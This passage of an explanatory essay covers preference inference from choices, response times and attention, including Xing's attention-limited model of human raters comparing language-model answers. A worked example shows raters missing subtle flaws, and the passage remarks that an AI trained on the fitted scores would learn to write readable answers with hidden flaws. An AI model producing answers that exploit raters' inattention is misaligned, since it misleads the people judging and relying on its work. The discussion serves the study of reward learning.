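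Response times can replace the assumption of symmetry, because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to tea, and let $F_{\text{tea}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{coffee}}(t)$ be the shares of tea and coffee choices made within $t$ seconds. Tea is at least as good as coffee on average if

$$F_{\text{coffee}}(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_{\text{tea}}(t) \quad\text{for every } t.$$

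Among the choices made within any given time, tea must be chosen at least as often as the alternative. Two hypothetical people both choose tea 60 times out of 100.

| Choices made within | Tom: tea | Tom: coffee | Mia: tea | Mia: coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If tea is also ahead at all the times in between, Tom prefers tea, and his slower choices of coffee look like errors. Mia's quick choices of coffee suggest that she sometimes wants it badly. The test is inconclusive for her because coffee is ahead at first and tea at the end. An observer who only counted her choices would have concluded that she prefers tea.

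To see why the test works, let $D$ be how much better tea seems at a given moment, with a negative value when coffee seems better. Its average is

$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(D > v) - P(D < -v)\big]\,dv.$$

The choices made within a given time are those for which the difference exceeded some size $v$. If tea is never behind, then for every $v$, differences larger than $v$ are at least as common in favour of tea as in favour of coffee. The expression in brackets is therefore never negative, so the average isn't either. The observer needs to know only that larger differences lead to faster choices, not how many seconds correspond to a given difference.

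If the noise is symmetric, as in the Boltzmann model, and the chooser follows this rule about time, the test identifies every preference correctly. Given enough data, the observer therefore loses nothing by not assuming symmetry.

The rule about time fails for habits. Norman's driver turns towards home without hesitation, but his speed doesn't mean he would rather be home than have fish. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that such impulses are a complication. The test also deals only with noise. If thinking of a large number makes a keyboard seem more valuable every time, someone using the test will mistake the inflated value for what the buyer wants.

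### Close options and hidden differences

When people split almost evenly between two options, an observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the options are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one may be much better in a way that is hard to see. This matters when people compare answers to train a language model, because a hurried rater is likely to miss a subtle flaw in a fluent answer.

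In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing the first option over the second, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are

$$\eta + \beta \times (\text{real difference in value}).$$

Here $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, and $\beta$ measures attention. Unlike in the usual Boltzmann model, $\beta$ can vary between pairs of options. With no default tendency, a difference of 0.2 with attention 1 produces a 55% majority, and so does a difference of 2 with attention 0.1. More votes would confirm the 55% but would not distinguish the two cases, just as more offers for the keyboard could not separate bias from taste.

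Even when most people choose the better option in every pair, a standard model can rank the options wrongly. Suppose answer A is correct but dense, B is readable with a subtle flaw, and C is readable with an obvious flaw. Their real values are 2, 1 and 0. Raters find it hard to compare A with either B or C, but easily see that B is better than C. The numbers below follow Xing's example, with the model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair.

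| Pair | Real difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.3% |

The model has to give each answer a single score. If C's score is fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores $a$ and $b$ approximately satisfy

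$$2a - b = 0.2, \qquad 2b - a = 0.4,$$

so $a \approx 0.27$ and $b \approx 0.33$. The model puts B first, although A is the best answer and won both of its comparisons. With 1,000 votes on each pair, A collects 1,050 votes in total and B collects 1,097, because B's win over C was so clear. An AI trained on these scores would learn to write readable answers with subtle flaws.

The observer can sometimes tell that single scores don't explain the votes. If they did, the log odds for A over B and B over C would add up to the log odds for A over C. Here the sum is 0.6, but the log odds for A over C are 0.1. Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance ($p = 0.008$). The excess is small, and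 Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and questions could also have caused it.

### What response times and gaze add

To study time and attention, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. The choices showed a fair amount about which bar was closer (0.33 bits per choice) but almost nothing about how much closer it was (0.0001 bits). Response times showed more about the size of the difference (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

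When the real difference between the bars was the same, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, enough to turn an even chance into about 71%. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

Xing sees response times as a way to separate close options from hidden differences. The experiment only partly supports this, because the bars were in plain view. A rater who misses a subtle flaw might choose quickly. A rater who suspects a flaw might search for a long time, just as they would with two equally good answers. The test that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose has the same limitation, because response times reflect the difference a person perceives. The test would show which answer seemed better to the raters, even if they had all missed the flaw.

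The observer could learn more by changing how much people notice. If raters still split evenly after someone points out the differences between two answers, the answers are probably close in value. If they move towards one answer, and the explanation was fair to both, they had probably missed the difference before. Xing leaves experiments on extra time, information and AI assistance to future work.

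Better attention would also save a great deal of data. To identify the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error, an observer who knows $\beta$ and the size of the difference $\delta$ needs at least

$$\frac{3.24}{(\beta\delta)^2}$$

votes. That is 81 when $\beta\delta$ is 0.2, and 8,100 when attention is a tenth as strong.

### What an observer could record and what it would have to ask

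An AI assistant can record many of these signs without interrupting anyone. A shopping assistant, for example, can time a person's choices and record which product pages they opened, how long they spent on each and whether they went back. Recording gaze requires a camera or an eye tracker, and people should know about it. All these records are more useful when the same person makes similar choices many times, because the observer can then tell whether a choice was slow for that person. People also differ in how their choices respond to the same difference between options. In the bar experiment, some participants' choices were six times as sensitive to it as others'.

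A person's beliefs about the options are much harder to observe. A shopper who spends a minute on the page for a cheap printer may or may not have noticed the price of the ink. The assistant could ask the shopper what they expect the printer to cost over a year, which is a small version of Bernheim and colleagues' tables.

Asking before the choice also gives the person a chance to correct a misunderstanding. People who filled in the tables first made errors in 11% of riskless tasks, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but their choices between gambles were much the same. The assistant would have to ask such questions sparingly, because 20 choices with tables and confidence ratings took people about 35 minutes.

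If the assistant asks how sure the person is, it should also ask why. If the person says "I'm not certain I understood the warranty," the assistant has a reason to explain the warranty before placing the order. But a person who says "It might break" may understand the risk and have decided to take it.
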